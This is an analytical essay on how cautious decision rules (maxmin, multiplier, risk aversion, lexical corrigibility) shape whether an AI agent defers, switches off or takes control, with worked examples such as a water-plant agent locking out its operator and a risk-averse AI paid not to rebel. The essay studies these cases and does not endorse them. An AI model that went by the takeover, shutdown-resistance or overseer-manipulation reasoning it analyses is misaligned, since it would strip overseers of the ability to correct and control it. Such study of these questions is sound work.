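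Of the 35 ambiguity-averse participants in the analysis, 57% valued the bet exactly as before and 31% valued it less. About half were indifferent to the message, and 37% would have paid to avoid it. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may follow a dynamically consistent rule or may disregard messages that would make them worse off. Either would remove the reason to avoid information, but in the second case an agent could also disregard its overseer.

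### Does information aversion discredit these rules?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion can make an agent turn down information. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of their critique, returns to Ellsberg's urn, with black now making up the known third of the balls. A maxmin agent that bets on "red or yellow" for a prize of 10 has an expected payoff of 6.7. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, and may switch its bet from red to black if it isn't. It would switch, because the urn might contain no red balls. But its bet would then amount to "black or yellow", which has an expected payoff of only 3.3 in the worst case, so the agent would rather not be told whether the ball is yellow.

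They judge a choice rational if the person would still stand by it after seeing an analysis of it. They expect that people who saw where their ambiguity aversion led would be embarrassed, much as people are when somebody points out an error in their reasoning about probability. Their objection about sunk costs applies even to dynamically consistent agents. Siniscalchi accepts the test, but he argues that if somebody has thought the matter through and still holds these preferences, critics who call them irrational are only expressing their own taste.

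That reply is weaker for an artificial agent, because a designer chooses its decision rule and can reject one that leads it to avoid its overseer. Neth thinks it is reasonable to suggest that designers not build such agents if they create significant risk. But he thinks this would have a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI systems that act for them to share those attitudes.

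Designers can avoid the problem and still keep some caution. The multiplier rule with a single reference model protects against misspecification and gives the agent no reason to avoid the coin. It does this by representing the agent's beliefs about the bit as a single probability, so it is better suited to a designer who can justify that probability than to one who knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

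## When does guarding against the worst case mean taking control?

In the hotel game, a refusal could at worst leave Alice without a room. For many systems, stopping is more harmful. Suppose an agent runs a city's water plant. A mistake in its objective could damage the supply, and so could orders from the wrong person.

Under model 1, the agent's objective is wrong because its target for treating the water contains an error, which the honest and competent human operator would notice and correct. Under model 2, the objective is correct, but someone who wants to poison the supply has blackmailed the operator or stolen her login. The payoffs below are illustrative, and h is the harm this attacker would do.

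| The agent's move | Model 1: wrong objective, sound overseer | Model 2: right objective, captured overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | -100 | 10 |
| Defer | 5 | -h |
| Switch off | 0 | -h |

If the agent takes control, it locks the operator out of the plant, and nobody can stop the damage if its objective is wrong. If it defers, a sound operator can correct the objective, but a captured operator can act unchecked. Switching itself off doesn't help under model 2, because the intruder can then run the plant without the agent.

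The worst case is -100 for taking control and -h for deferring, so a maxmin agent takes control whenever h exceeds 100, even if the chance that an intruder has the operator's login is only one in a million. If h is below 100, deferring and switching off have the same worst case, -h. Deferring is better under model 1 and no worse under model 2, so an agent that breaks the tie sensibly will defer.

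A Bayesian that gives model 2 probability p values taking control at -100(1 − p) + 10p and deferring at 5(1 − p) − hp. It takes control only if

p > 105/(115 + h)

This threshold is one third for h = 200 and about 64% for h = 50. At h = 50, a maxmin agent defers however likely model 2 is. Neither rule is always more deferential. If the stakes are high enough, the Bayesian agent also takes control at low probabilities. At p = 1%, it does so once h exceeds 10,385.

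The multiplier rule lies between the two. With p = 1% and h = 200, the scores are:

| θ | Take control | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | -98.9 | 2.95 | defer |
| 100 | -99.3 | -1.5 | defer |
| 50 | -99.6 | -18.3 | defer |
| 20 | -99.8 | -108.0 | take control |

The agent stops deferring and takes control when θ falls below about 22. At θ = 20, when the agent evaluates deferring, the imaginary opponent can raise the probability of a captured overseer from 1% to over 99%. Extreme caution made Rob switch itself off in the hotel game, but here it leads to a takeover because switching off is no longer safe.

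### Which disasters are on the list

A maxmin agent's choice depends on which disasters its designers included. If they leave out model 2, it defers. If they leave out model 1, control is better under the only remaining model, so the agent takes control, as it would under any of the other rules.

Suppose the designers add a model in which the objective is so badly wrong that taking control loses 1,000. With h = 200, the maxmin agent goes back to deferring. If they then add a worse intruder, with h = 2,000, it takes control again. The designers could keep reversing the result this way, since they can nearly always imagine a worse disaster on either side. If taking control, deferring and switching off all risk the same worst loss, such as the death of everybody in the city, maxmin scores them equally and gives no guidance.

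The two models are also extreme in treating capture as either certain or impossible. Suppose instead that each model gives some probability q that the overseer is captured, with the objective wrong otherwise, and that the agent can rule out any q above a limit, q-max. The worst case for taking control is still -100, at q = 0. The worst case for deferring is now 5 − (5 + h) × q-max. The agent takes control only if

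q-max > 105/(5 + h)

For h = 200, the limit is about 51%. A maxmin agent that knows capture is at most 40% likely therefore defers, because its worst case is -77 if it defers and -100 if it takes control. A Bayesian that puts the probability of capture at exactly 40% takes control. So the takeover comes less from maxmin itself than from including near-certain capture in the list of models. A designer with good evidence that capture is rare can build that evidence into the models. If the models put the probability of capture at no more than 1%, a maxmin agent takes control only when h exceeds 10,495.

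Such evidence may be hard to get, since somebody who can capture an overseer will probably try to make her appear uncompromised. Conversely, an attacker who wants the agent to lock out an honest operator may only need to make it seem possible that the operator has been captured.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

Now suppose the plant has mechanical valves that close when the agent stops, and only engineers on site can reopen them. Switching off then has a payoff of zero under both models, and a maxmin agent chooses it for any positive h.

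The other rules also become much less likely to produce a takeover. With h = 200, the Bayesian takes control only if the probability of capture is above 91%, whereas the threshold was one third before. It defers if that probability is below 2.4% and switches off in between. The multiplier agent with p = 1% defers when θ is above about 127, switches off when θ is below that, and never takes control.

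In general, if switching off guarantees a payoff of s under every model, a maxmin agent takes control only if its worst-case payoff from doing so exceeds s. This safe-inaction condition lets designers prevent takeovers by making shutdown safe, without changing the decision rule or estimating how likely capture is.

But safe inaction doesn't make the agent defer. If the list of possibilities includes a captured overseer and deferring to her would be harmful, maxmin Rob's successor at the water plant stops working, even when the overseer is almost certainly honest. The payoff of zero for stopping must also include everything that follows from it. A city can manage with closed valves for an hour, but not for a month. And some agents have no safe way to stop, such as Soares and colleagues' example of an agent halfway through constructing a building.

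### Whether control can be handed back

Suppose the lockout expires after a day instead of being permanent. This reduces the loss from a wrong objective from 100 to 20, while control still yields 10 under model 2. A maxmin agent now takes control whenever h exceeds 20. With h = 200, a Bayesian agent takes control when p exceeds 10.6%, compared with one third under a permanent lockout.

A temporary takeover does less damage, but that also makes a cautious agent resort to it more often. When the day ends, the agent faces the same choice again, and a maxmin agent will renew the lockout if nothing has ruled out model 2. The time limit works only if something outside the agent's control enforces it.

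Designers can also make deferring easier to undo. If engineers would detect an intruder within an hour and limit the harm, h, to 50, the maxmin agent defers. Requiring two people to approve dangerous orders would also lower h or make capture less likely. These measures protect the city whichever decision rule the agent uses.

However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which constructs goals that lead an agent to accept changes, notes that significant damage may occur before anyone can request a change. It also points out that an AI might prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of another action.

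A takeover may also happen gradually, without any single step that looks like a lockout. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of the off-switch game that has many rounds and measures how much control humans have lost on a scale from 0 to 1. Each action can raise this measure by an amount that reflects the action's risk. A corrigible agent may not choose any action that raises the expected loss of control above what doing nothing would produce.

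### Correction or interference

In the water-plant table, only model 1 gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer. Suppose the agent is sure that its objective is right and doubts only whether the overseer is sound. Taking control then yields 10 either way, while deferring yields at most 10 if she is sound and -h if she isn't. Control now dominates deferring, just as deferring dominated acting when the overseer never erred, so even an agent with no caution would take control.

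*The Veto Variable* examines this case in more detail. It calls an agent "settled" if the agent expects no corrective value from human intervention. Such an agent doesn't expect an override to tell it anything useful about its goal or its competence, and it doesn't expect humans to catch its mistakes. The possibility of an override then lowers the goal's expected attainment by

d = v × L

where v is the probability of an override and L is the average loss if one happens. A 5% chance of an override that loses 40 lowers it by 2. If the same oversight also caught errors worth 3 on average, the agent would gain 1 by keeping it.

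So an agent can be certain of its objective and still have a reason to keep its overseer, as long as it doubts its ability to carry that objective out. The water agent might know exactly what clean water is and still misread a sensor. Doubt about competence could therefore support deference when designers can't make the agent doubt its goal.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a misaligned agent that loses future reward if humans shut it down. If the agent is patient enough or the shutdown risk is large enough, it has a strong incentive to remove human control in advance. The result excludes unusual reward functions that value shutdown above continued operation. It also depends on the agent treating shutdown as a loss, as a settled agent does.

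An agent's concern for people doesn't necessarily protect its overseer. Under model 2, the agent takes control to save the city. *The Veto Variable* argues that a correctly specified welfare goal rules out destroying the people it covers, but may still permit weakening the few who can override the agent.

Suppose the agent adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulating the overseers harms only them. This harm can deter the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal's maximum value that manipulation would secure. Ten operators in a city of a million are 0.001% of the population, so the harm to them could not deter manipulation that secured more than 0.001% of that value. This reasoning assumes that the goal's maximum value equals the population's total welfare, which is doubtful for a water plant but less so for a system meant to serve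 all of humanity.

The gap closes if being subject to unaccountable power harms everyone who lives under it, or if the goal treats the overseers' autonomy as a constraint that no total can outweigh. Agents may also depend on people for power, hardware and maintenance. If an agent would lose more from losing that support than from the risk of an override, complying is better even if removing humanity would take no resources and be certain to succeed. This reason to comply weakens as agents become more self-sufficient, and it doesn't apply to locking out a few operators.

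### Risk aversion instead of ambiguity aversion

Caution might also discourage takeovers. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Each extra dollar would be worth less to the AI than the one before, so it would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Unlike ambiguity aversion, this kind of caution comes from how the AI values outcomes and not from doubt about their probabilities. Their main example uses the utility function

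u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), with α = 0.01

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe isn't worth much more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI has goals that its developers didn't intend. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The developers offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. An offer of x dollars is enough if

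0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that was neutral towards risk would want more than half the universe.

The required payment depends on the gap between the two probabilities:

x > (1/α) × log( P(payment) / (P(payment) − P(success)) )

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Smallest sufficient offer |
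|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50.9% | 51% | $624 |
| 51% or more | 51% | none |

No offer of payment can dissuade an AI from rebelling once rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. An AI that is nearly certain to win will therefore rebel. Forethought accepts this limit, and hopes that developers can make deals with earlier, weaker AIs and use their work to align the stronger ones. Salamon described the same limit in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Trade is possible in a middle range, where the AI is strong enough to be a threat but more confident of receiving its reward than of escaping.

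More risk aversion isn't always better. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals, giving up the chance of $394 to be nearly sure of getting something. Much weaker risk aversion can still be useful. With α = 0.000001, the required offer is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could be economical for a very capable AI.

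### Why the same formula gives opposite advice

With a single reference model, the multiplier rule ranks options the same way as this utility function if θ = 1/α. An AI with α = 0.01 therefore behaves like a multiplier agent with θ = 100, measured in dollars. The same formula makes the water agent lock out its operator when θ is 20, but makes the paid AI content with $394.

The two examples differ in their worst outcomes. In the payment example, the worst outcome is having $0, and the AI risks this whether it rebels or cooperates. The agent at the water plant faces a disaster that it can prevent only by taking control.

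Forethought considers such disasters too. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a catastrophe that is as bad for the AI as losing $2,000. A successful rebellion would prevent it, while a payment of $394 would only soften it. The AI has a 10% chance of the full catastrophe if it rebels, compared with a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the softened one if it cooperates. The AI still cooperates because its utility function makes the full catastrophe about 51 times as bad as the softened one.

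The reasoning holds only if the AI is paid even when the catastrophe happens. Suppose the AI thinks it has only a 40% chance of being paid in that case. The probability of the full catastrophe if it cooperates is then 12%, which is more than 10%, so no offer will stop it from rebelling. This problem can arise when the overseer is captured, since an intruder who has taken over the company's systems is unlikely to pay the AI.

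Whether the AI follows risky instructions also depends on how confident it is that it would receive and spend its payment during a catastrophe. If it is more than 50% confident, it will obey an instruction that roughly doubles the chance of a catastrophe. At 90% it tolerates a tenfold increase, and at 99.9% a thousandfold increase. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. The proposal therefore combines risk aversion with following instructions and rules rather than with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

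Taking control could make the distant future more predictable for the AI, which a risk-averse agent would like. But in Forethought's example, where success is worth 1,000 units, this raises the required payment only from 392.95 to 393.18 units, however unpredictable the alternatives are.

Critics of the proposal also worry that risk-averse AIs would merely wait until a takeover is safer for them. A less cautious AI, they argue, might try too early, fail, and give the world much clearer evidence of danger than any deal would. Defenders answer that an early attempt might succeed, and that paid AIs could do useful safety work in the meantime.

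Another objection is that developers are themselves a continuing threat to the AI's wealth. Even if escaping is risky today, the chance that developers will eventually stop paying the AI may add up to a greater risk. Defenders reply that an AI with α = 0.01 cares mainly about its next $400. At $10 a day, it can expect to earn that in 40 days, well before most such threats become important.

The problem is harder if an AI believes rival AIs may be about to seize power. It can't treat waiting as safe, because its income and everything else it values may disappear if it does nothing. The safe-inaction condition applies here too, and small payments don't satisfy it. Critics also doubt that training with small sums would shape behaviour when the stakes are enormous.

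### Ranking deference above the task

Deference that depends on an agent's uncertainty can disappear when the agent becomes confident or starts guarding against a different worst case. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi makes deference a separate goal that ranks above the task. The agent has five goals, in descending order of weight: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference goal gives the agent +1 for waiting for approval and -1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

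A simplified version with just deference and the task shows what this does at the water plant. Let h be 200 again, and give the deference goal a weight of 110, so that each move gains or loses 110 on top of its task payoff:

| The agent's move | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | -210 | -100 |
| Defer | 115 | -90 |
| Switch off | -110 | -310 |

Deferring is now best under both models. Each decision rule respects dominance, so the Bayesian, maxmin and multiplier agents all defer, whatever probability they give to capture. The designer no longer has to work out how a particular kind of caution will affect the agent.

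The weight has to be large enough, though. If h were 400, deferring would be worth -290 under model 2, and a maxmin agent would take control again. Nayebi avoids this by limiting the task payoff to between −B and B and requiring

weight on deference > weight on truth + ½ × weight on reversibility + B × weight on the task

Under this and two similar conditions, Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for approval when it can. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes, and however information is divided between the human and the agent, so it avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found, in which giving the human better information could make the agent defer less.

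If task payoffs have no limit, no finite penalty for disobeying a shutdown command is large enough to guarantee obedience. So, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains in discussing work by Benavoli and colleagues, an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that disobeying the command is never permissible. Designers must instead give the command lexical priority, meaning that the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to choose among those that obey.

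The most obvious drawback is that such an agent also obeys a captured overseer. Under model 2 it waits for the blackmailed operator's decision, and the city loses 200. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can do harm on average and a beneficial one can resist correction.

To guarantee that the agent does no net harm, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The overseer must be vigilant, meaning she always shuts the agent down when shutdown has the higher expected value. This assumption fails if she has been captured. Immediate shutdown must also have an expected value of at least zero, which may not hold for a plant that is dangerous to stop. Ranking deference first prevents the agent from taking control, but people still have to protect the overseer and make shutdown safe.

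The agent also has to learn the five goals, which it will do imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in a single round, the probability of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is at most C × ε. Here ε combines errors in the learned goals with errors in planning, and C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the agent would fail at most 2% of the time. But this bound assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation, including rare ones such as a stolen login, so good average accuracy isn't enough.

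According to Nayebi, existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. Attackers might also rewrite an agent's goals. No procedure can determine for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, though it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

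An agent that waits for permission may also be slow, and one that avoids irreversible effects may turn down valuable work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that technical solutions to the problem carry a high "safety tax" in reduced performance. It also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions and evidence, and that knowing more about how much AIs resist would help developers judge whether the solutions are worth the lost performance.

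## Does robust decision-making in economics lead to caution or to stronger action?

Guarding against a wrong model led the agent in the hotel game to switch itself off and the agent at the water plant to take control. Economists have found a similar split among decision-makers who have no overseer. A central bank that distrusts its model of the economy may change interest rates either less or more than a confident one would. An investor who doesn't know the odds may invest either earlier or later than one who does.

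### When the strength of a policy is uncertain

Suppose a policymaker wants some outcome to equal 1, and the outcome is b times the policy. If the policymaker knows that b is 1, the best policy is 1. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that a policymaker who is unsure of b but can assign probabilities to its values should do less.

Let b be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so that its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.25. If the loss is the square of the distance from the target, a policy of r has an expected loss of

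(1 − r)² + 0.25r²

The first term is the loss from missing the target on average. The second is the loss from unpredictability, which the policy creates because a stronger policy magnifies any error about b. Reducing r slightly below 1 barely raises the first term but noticeably lowers the second. The total loss is smallest at r = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

A maxmin policymaker who knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 chooses differently:

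| Policy | Loss if b = 0.5 | Loss if b = 1.5 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The worst loss is smallest at a policy of 1, where doing too little and doing too much are equally harmful. So the maxmin policymaker does more than the Bayesian, but no more than a policymaker with no doubts.

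This depends on the range being symmetric around 1. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* shows that if b is certain to be positive, the maxmin policy is the target divided by the midpoint of the range. If b is between 0.5 and 2.5, the policy falls to 0.67 times the target, because the main danger is that it has too much effect. It rises to 1.25 times the target if b is between 0.5 and 1.1, where the main danger is too little effect.

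If b might be zero or negative, the maxmin policymaker does nothing, because any action could make matters worse, while doing nothing guarantees a loss of 1. The policy changes abruptly, from 1 if b lies between 0.01 and 1.99 to zero if the range is -0.01 to 2.01. A Bayesian who treats every value in the range as equally likely would lower the policy only from 0.754 to 0.746. Over the wider range, doing nothing instead of setting the policy to 1 reduces the worst loss only from 1.02 to 1, and it gives up a perfect result if b turns out to be 1. Barlevy acknowledges that some people may find this "tail-wagging-the-dog" aspect of worst-case reasoning unappealing.

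### Central banks that react more strongly

Around 2000, several economists applied worst-case reasoning to interest rates and found that doubt made the central bank more active. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) studied a bank that follows a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the output gap (how far output is from its natural level). The bank wants to keep both stable but also wants to avoid large swings in the interest rate, so it offsets only part of any shock to the economy.

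Giannoni's bank knows only a range for how strongly spending responds to interest rates and a range for how strongly inflation responds to output. In the numerical example, each range is a 95% confidence interval. The worst case is that both responses are strong. Any part of the shock that the bank fails to offset then does more damage to inflation and output. Changes in interest rates also have a larger effect, which helps the bank, but the extra damage matters more when shocks fade as quickly as those in the estimated model. The bank therefore offsets more of the shock and accepts larger swings in the interest rate.

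With the response to the output gap fixed at 0.5, the results are:

| Rule | Response to inflation | Loss if the estimates are right | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without doubt | 2.22 | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| Maxmin | 8.29 | 2.46 | 3.02 |

The bank accepts a loss about 8% higher if its estimates are right in exchange for a loss about 8% lower in the worst case. Its response to inflation increases nearly fourfold, but its behaviour changes less than that figure suggests because inflation itself moves less under the stronger rule. If the estimates are right, the variance of the interest rate rises by about 41%. In a follow-up, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni found that a stronger response remains likely when the bank is also unsure how the shocks behave.

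Giannoni regards this bank as cautious because it cares more about bad outcomes than Brainard's policymaker does, and he writes that "caution induces the policymaker to be more responsive".

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, tested how far the result depends on what the bank fears. They used a two-equation model of inflation and output, estimated from postwar US data, and computed the best Taylor rule under several kinds of doubt:

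| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shocks only | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| The worst mix of shocks and model errors, with squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The worst mix of shocks and model errors, judged by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors that can change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| The same, but only in how inflation and output affect each other | 3.0 | 1.73 |

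The last two rows cover the largest errors under which a rule of this kind can still keep the economy stable. The more precisely the bank can specify the form of the error, the closer its rule is to the one it would use if it had no doubts. If the errors are constant over time, the bank responds less strongly to inflation than it would if it had no doubts.

Onatski and Stock attribute the strong responses to a particularly bad case, in which the economy is unstable on its own and monetary policy has almost no effect. Only a forceful rule can then keep inflation under control. In Brainard's setting, the same fear that policy might have no effect leads a maxmin policymaker to do nothing. The responses differ because Brainard's policymaker loses 1 by staying passive, while a passive central bank in an unstable economy could lose far more.

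### Barlevy's argument

These results led some economists to conclude that a concern for robustness makes policy more aggressive. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) argues that the effect depends on whether the losses from doing too much and doing too little are symmetric, so a concern for robustness does not by itself imply either caution or aggression.

One of his examples simplifies work by Thomas Sargent. A bank observes last period's shock and must decide how much of it to offset, without knowing how much will persist. If half of each shock carries over, the best policy is to offset half. Suppose the bank knows only that the share lies between 10% and 90%. Offsetting half would be wrong by the same amount at either extreme, but the error does more damage when shocks persist, because they build up. A maxmin bank balances the two losses by offsetting about 66%.

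A Bayesian who gave equal probability to 10% and 90% would offset even more, about 77%, so the stronger response doesn't come from focusing on the worst case. Barlevy makes the general point that a Bayesian with symmetric beliefs would also react more strongly than a bank that knew the persistence.

Another of his examples, based on Giannoni's model, shows that "aggressive" can be ambiguous when there are two goals. A shock raises inflation, and the bank can reduce inflation only by lowering output. Suppose the bank dislikes deviations in inflation and output equally. If one unit of lost output is sure to reduce inflation by one unit, the bank leaves half the shock in inflation. If the reduction might be as small as half a unit, a maxmin bank leaves 80% of the shock in inflation. It stabilises output more aggressively and inflation less aggressively, because it fears that fighting inflation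 will harm output too much.

Other researchers support Barlevy's view that the result depends on the details. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that policies that guard against the worst errors in a model's dynamics are less aggressive and come close to the rule they estimated from actual policy. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, warn that different assumptions about uncertainty can produce drastically different "robust" recommendations.

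### Waiting for better information

Monetary policy is about how strongly to act, but economists have also studied when to act if waiting brings information and the action is hard to undo.

An unemployed worker with a job offer can take it or wait for another. The lowest offer the worker will accept is called the reservation wage. In *Search and Knightian uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2004) showed that risk and ambiguity (which economists often call Knightian uncertainty) change the reservation wage in opposite directions.

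Riskier job offers can make a worker hold out for longer, because the worker can refuse a bad offer. Suppose the next offer will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the worker can always fall back on unemployment benefits worth 10. Waiting is worth 15, so the worker rejects any current offer below 15. If the next offer is instead 5 or 25 with equal probability, its average is still 15, but the worker can refuse the 5 and take the benefits. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5, so the worker rejects any current offer below 17.5.

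Ambiguity has the opposite effect. If offers are again 10 or 20, but the chance of the better one could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a maxmin worker assumes 30%. Waiting is then worth only 13, so the worker will now accept an offer of 14. Because the current offer is certain, pessimism lowers only the value of waiting.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2007), in *Irreversible investment and Knightian uncertainty*, turned to firms that can't reverse an investment. There ambiguity has the opposite effect and delays the decision. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, set out to reconcile the two results. They treat both the worker and the firm as holding an option, which they can exercise now or keep. In each period, a maxmin decision-maker compares

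payoff from stopping

with

payoff from continuing this period + discount factor × worst-case value of the option next period

If the payoff from stopping is certain, ambiguity lowers only the value of continuing, so the decision-maker stops sooner. This is the case in the job-search model, where the worker knows the wage when accepting a job. If the payoff from stopping is also ambiguous, both values fall and the decision-maker may stop later. This is the case for the firm, which still doesn't know what profits its investment will bring when it invests.

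Miao and Wang illustrate the first case with a project that an investor can buy for 145. It is worth 100 today and rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods. The discount factor is 0.2, so a payoff next period counts for a fifth of the same payoff now. Suppose the value has risen to 150 after one period. Investing at that point earns 5. If the investor waits and the value rises again, to 225, investing earns 80.

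- **Known odds.** If the chance of another rise is 50%, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits.
- **Ambiguous odds.** If the chance might be 50% or 25%, the worst-case value of waiting is 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, so the investor buys at once.

The 150 could also be uncertain. If the project will turn out to be worth either 100 or 200, and the chance of 200 might be as low as 25%, investing now has a worst-case expected payoff of 125 − 145 = −20. If the 225 in the next period is still certain, waiting remains worth 4, so the maxmin investor waits. The published version, *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (2011), concludes more generally that the effect depends on the relative degrees of ambiguity about continuing and stopping.

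An investor who is pessimistic enough about waiting may ignore its value altogether. If the chance of another rise could be zero, waiting is worth nothing in the worst case, so the investor buys as soon as the project is worth more than its price. Miao and Wang show that this rule, which economists usually call short-sighted, can be optimal for someone extremely averse to ambiguity.

The model also covers a firm deciding whether to close. Suppose staying open is worth 12 on average and the firm could sell its assets for 10. If pessimism about profits lowers the value of staying open to 8, the firm closes. But if the sale price is also ambiguous and might be only 6, the firm stays open, even though its prospects look worse than before.

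Some evidence suggests that people's timing follows the pattern expected when the payoff from stopping is certain. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack estimated how ambiguous companies' prospects were and compared this with when executives exercised their stock options. More volatility led executives to hold their options longer, while more ambiguity made them more likely to exercise early.

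### How far the analogy with oversight goes

By analogy, an agent that defers is like an investor who waits, and an agent that acts without asking is like one who exercises an option. Switching off resembles a policy of zero. The economic results then line up with what cautious rules do in the off-switch game:

| Where the doubt lies | Economic result | Analogue in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What waiting will bring | The worker settles sooner | Doubt about the overseer favours acting |
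| What the action will bring | The investor may wait longer | Doubt about the objective favours deferring |
| Whether the policy helps or harms, with a limited loss from doing nothing | The policymaker does nothing | The agent switches off if that is safe |
| How much damage an unchecked shock will do | The central bank responds more strongly | The agent may take control if stopping is unsafe |

The option models are also relevant to delay, which the basic off-switch game leaves out. In the hotel example with model B, deferring to an Alice who never errs is worth 18 and booking outright is worth 10, but the room might sell before she answers. If Rob knows the chance of that is 25%, deferring is worth 13.5 and he asks. If he knows only that the chance is between zero and 50%, the worst-case value of deferring is 9, and a maxmin Rob books without asking. He has no doubts about Alice, and would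 ask her if the hotel held the room until she replied.

Like the firm that won't close, an agent that is pessimistic about carrying on may still carry on if it is more pessimistic about shutting down.

The analogy with human oversight fails in one important respect, because none of these economic models includes a second party who can be wrong about the decision or be overruled. An investor who waits learns what the project is worth and then makes the choice, so waiting is more like getting perfectly reliable advice than accepting a binding answer. Nobody can wrongly refuse the investor permission, and no intruder can impersonate someone in authority and order a purchase, as the attacker could in the water plant example with the captured overseer.

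The households in Giannoni's model know the facts about their own behaviour that the central bank lacks, but the bank can't ask them which policy to follow, and they can't veto its choice. So when the bank responds more strongly to inflation, it doesn't take power away from anyone who was supposed to supervise it. An AI agent that acts before its overseer can answer may gain time and avoid her errors, but it also takes the decision away from her, and these models have no term for that loss.

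## When do pessimistic agents ask a mentor for help, and does the asking last?

So far Rob has made one decision at a time, with fixed beliefs. An agent that books hotels for years can learn from how its bookings turn out and from watching Alice choose. Researchers usually call the person who helps such an agent a mentor. A mentor picks the action herself whenever the agent asks, while an overseer in the off-switch game can only approve or reject a proposal.

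A mentor is useful to a pessimistic agent because pessimism limits what the agent can learn on its own. A maxmin agent avoids any action that might turn out badly, so it never learns which of its pessimistic predictions were wrong. If the mentor takes one of those actions, the agent can observe the result.

### How the pessimistic agent works

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent along these lines. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1. It values a policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, by the average reward it expects, with less weight on later rewards. At every step the agent does four things:

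1. It updates its probabilities over a list of world-models by Bayes' rule. Each world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.
2. It counts models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a share β. With β = 95%, it ignores the least likely models as long as they make up less than 5% between them.
3. It scores each policy by its value under the counted model that is worst for that policy, and selects the policy with the highest score.
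4. It either follows this policy or asks the mentor.

The second and third steps amount to the maxmin rule, except that the agent makes a new list of models each time. This makes the rule less sensitive to far-fetched models. One angry review with a weight of 2% lowered Rob's maxmin score for the hotel from 10 to -50, but with β = 95% Rob would have ignored it.

For the fourth step, the agent compares two numbers. It asks if

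X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Y is the score of the agent's own best policy from the third step. To get X, the agent draws a world-model at random from its whole list, in proportion to their probabilities, and draws a model of the mentor in the same way. X is what that mentor would earn in that world. Z is a positive random number, for example between 0 and 2, so the agent is more likely to ask the further X is above Y.

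Suppose Rob can book Alice's usual hotel or a new one with excellent reviews. If Rob asks, Alice will pick a favourite of her own that Rob doesn't know about. The values are illustrative:

| World-model | Probability | Usual hotel | New hotel | Alice's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new hotel's reviews are accurate | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The new hotel's reviews are fake | 27% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
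| Both hotels have got much worse | 3% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Rob's choice depends on β, which sets how pessimistic it is:

| β | Models Rob counts | Rob's own plan | Y | Chance that Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | the first | new hotel | 0.9 | 0% |
| 95% | the first two | usual hotel | 0.6 | 5% |
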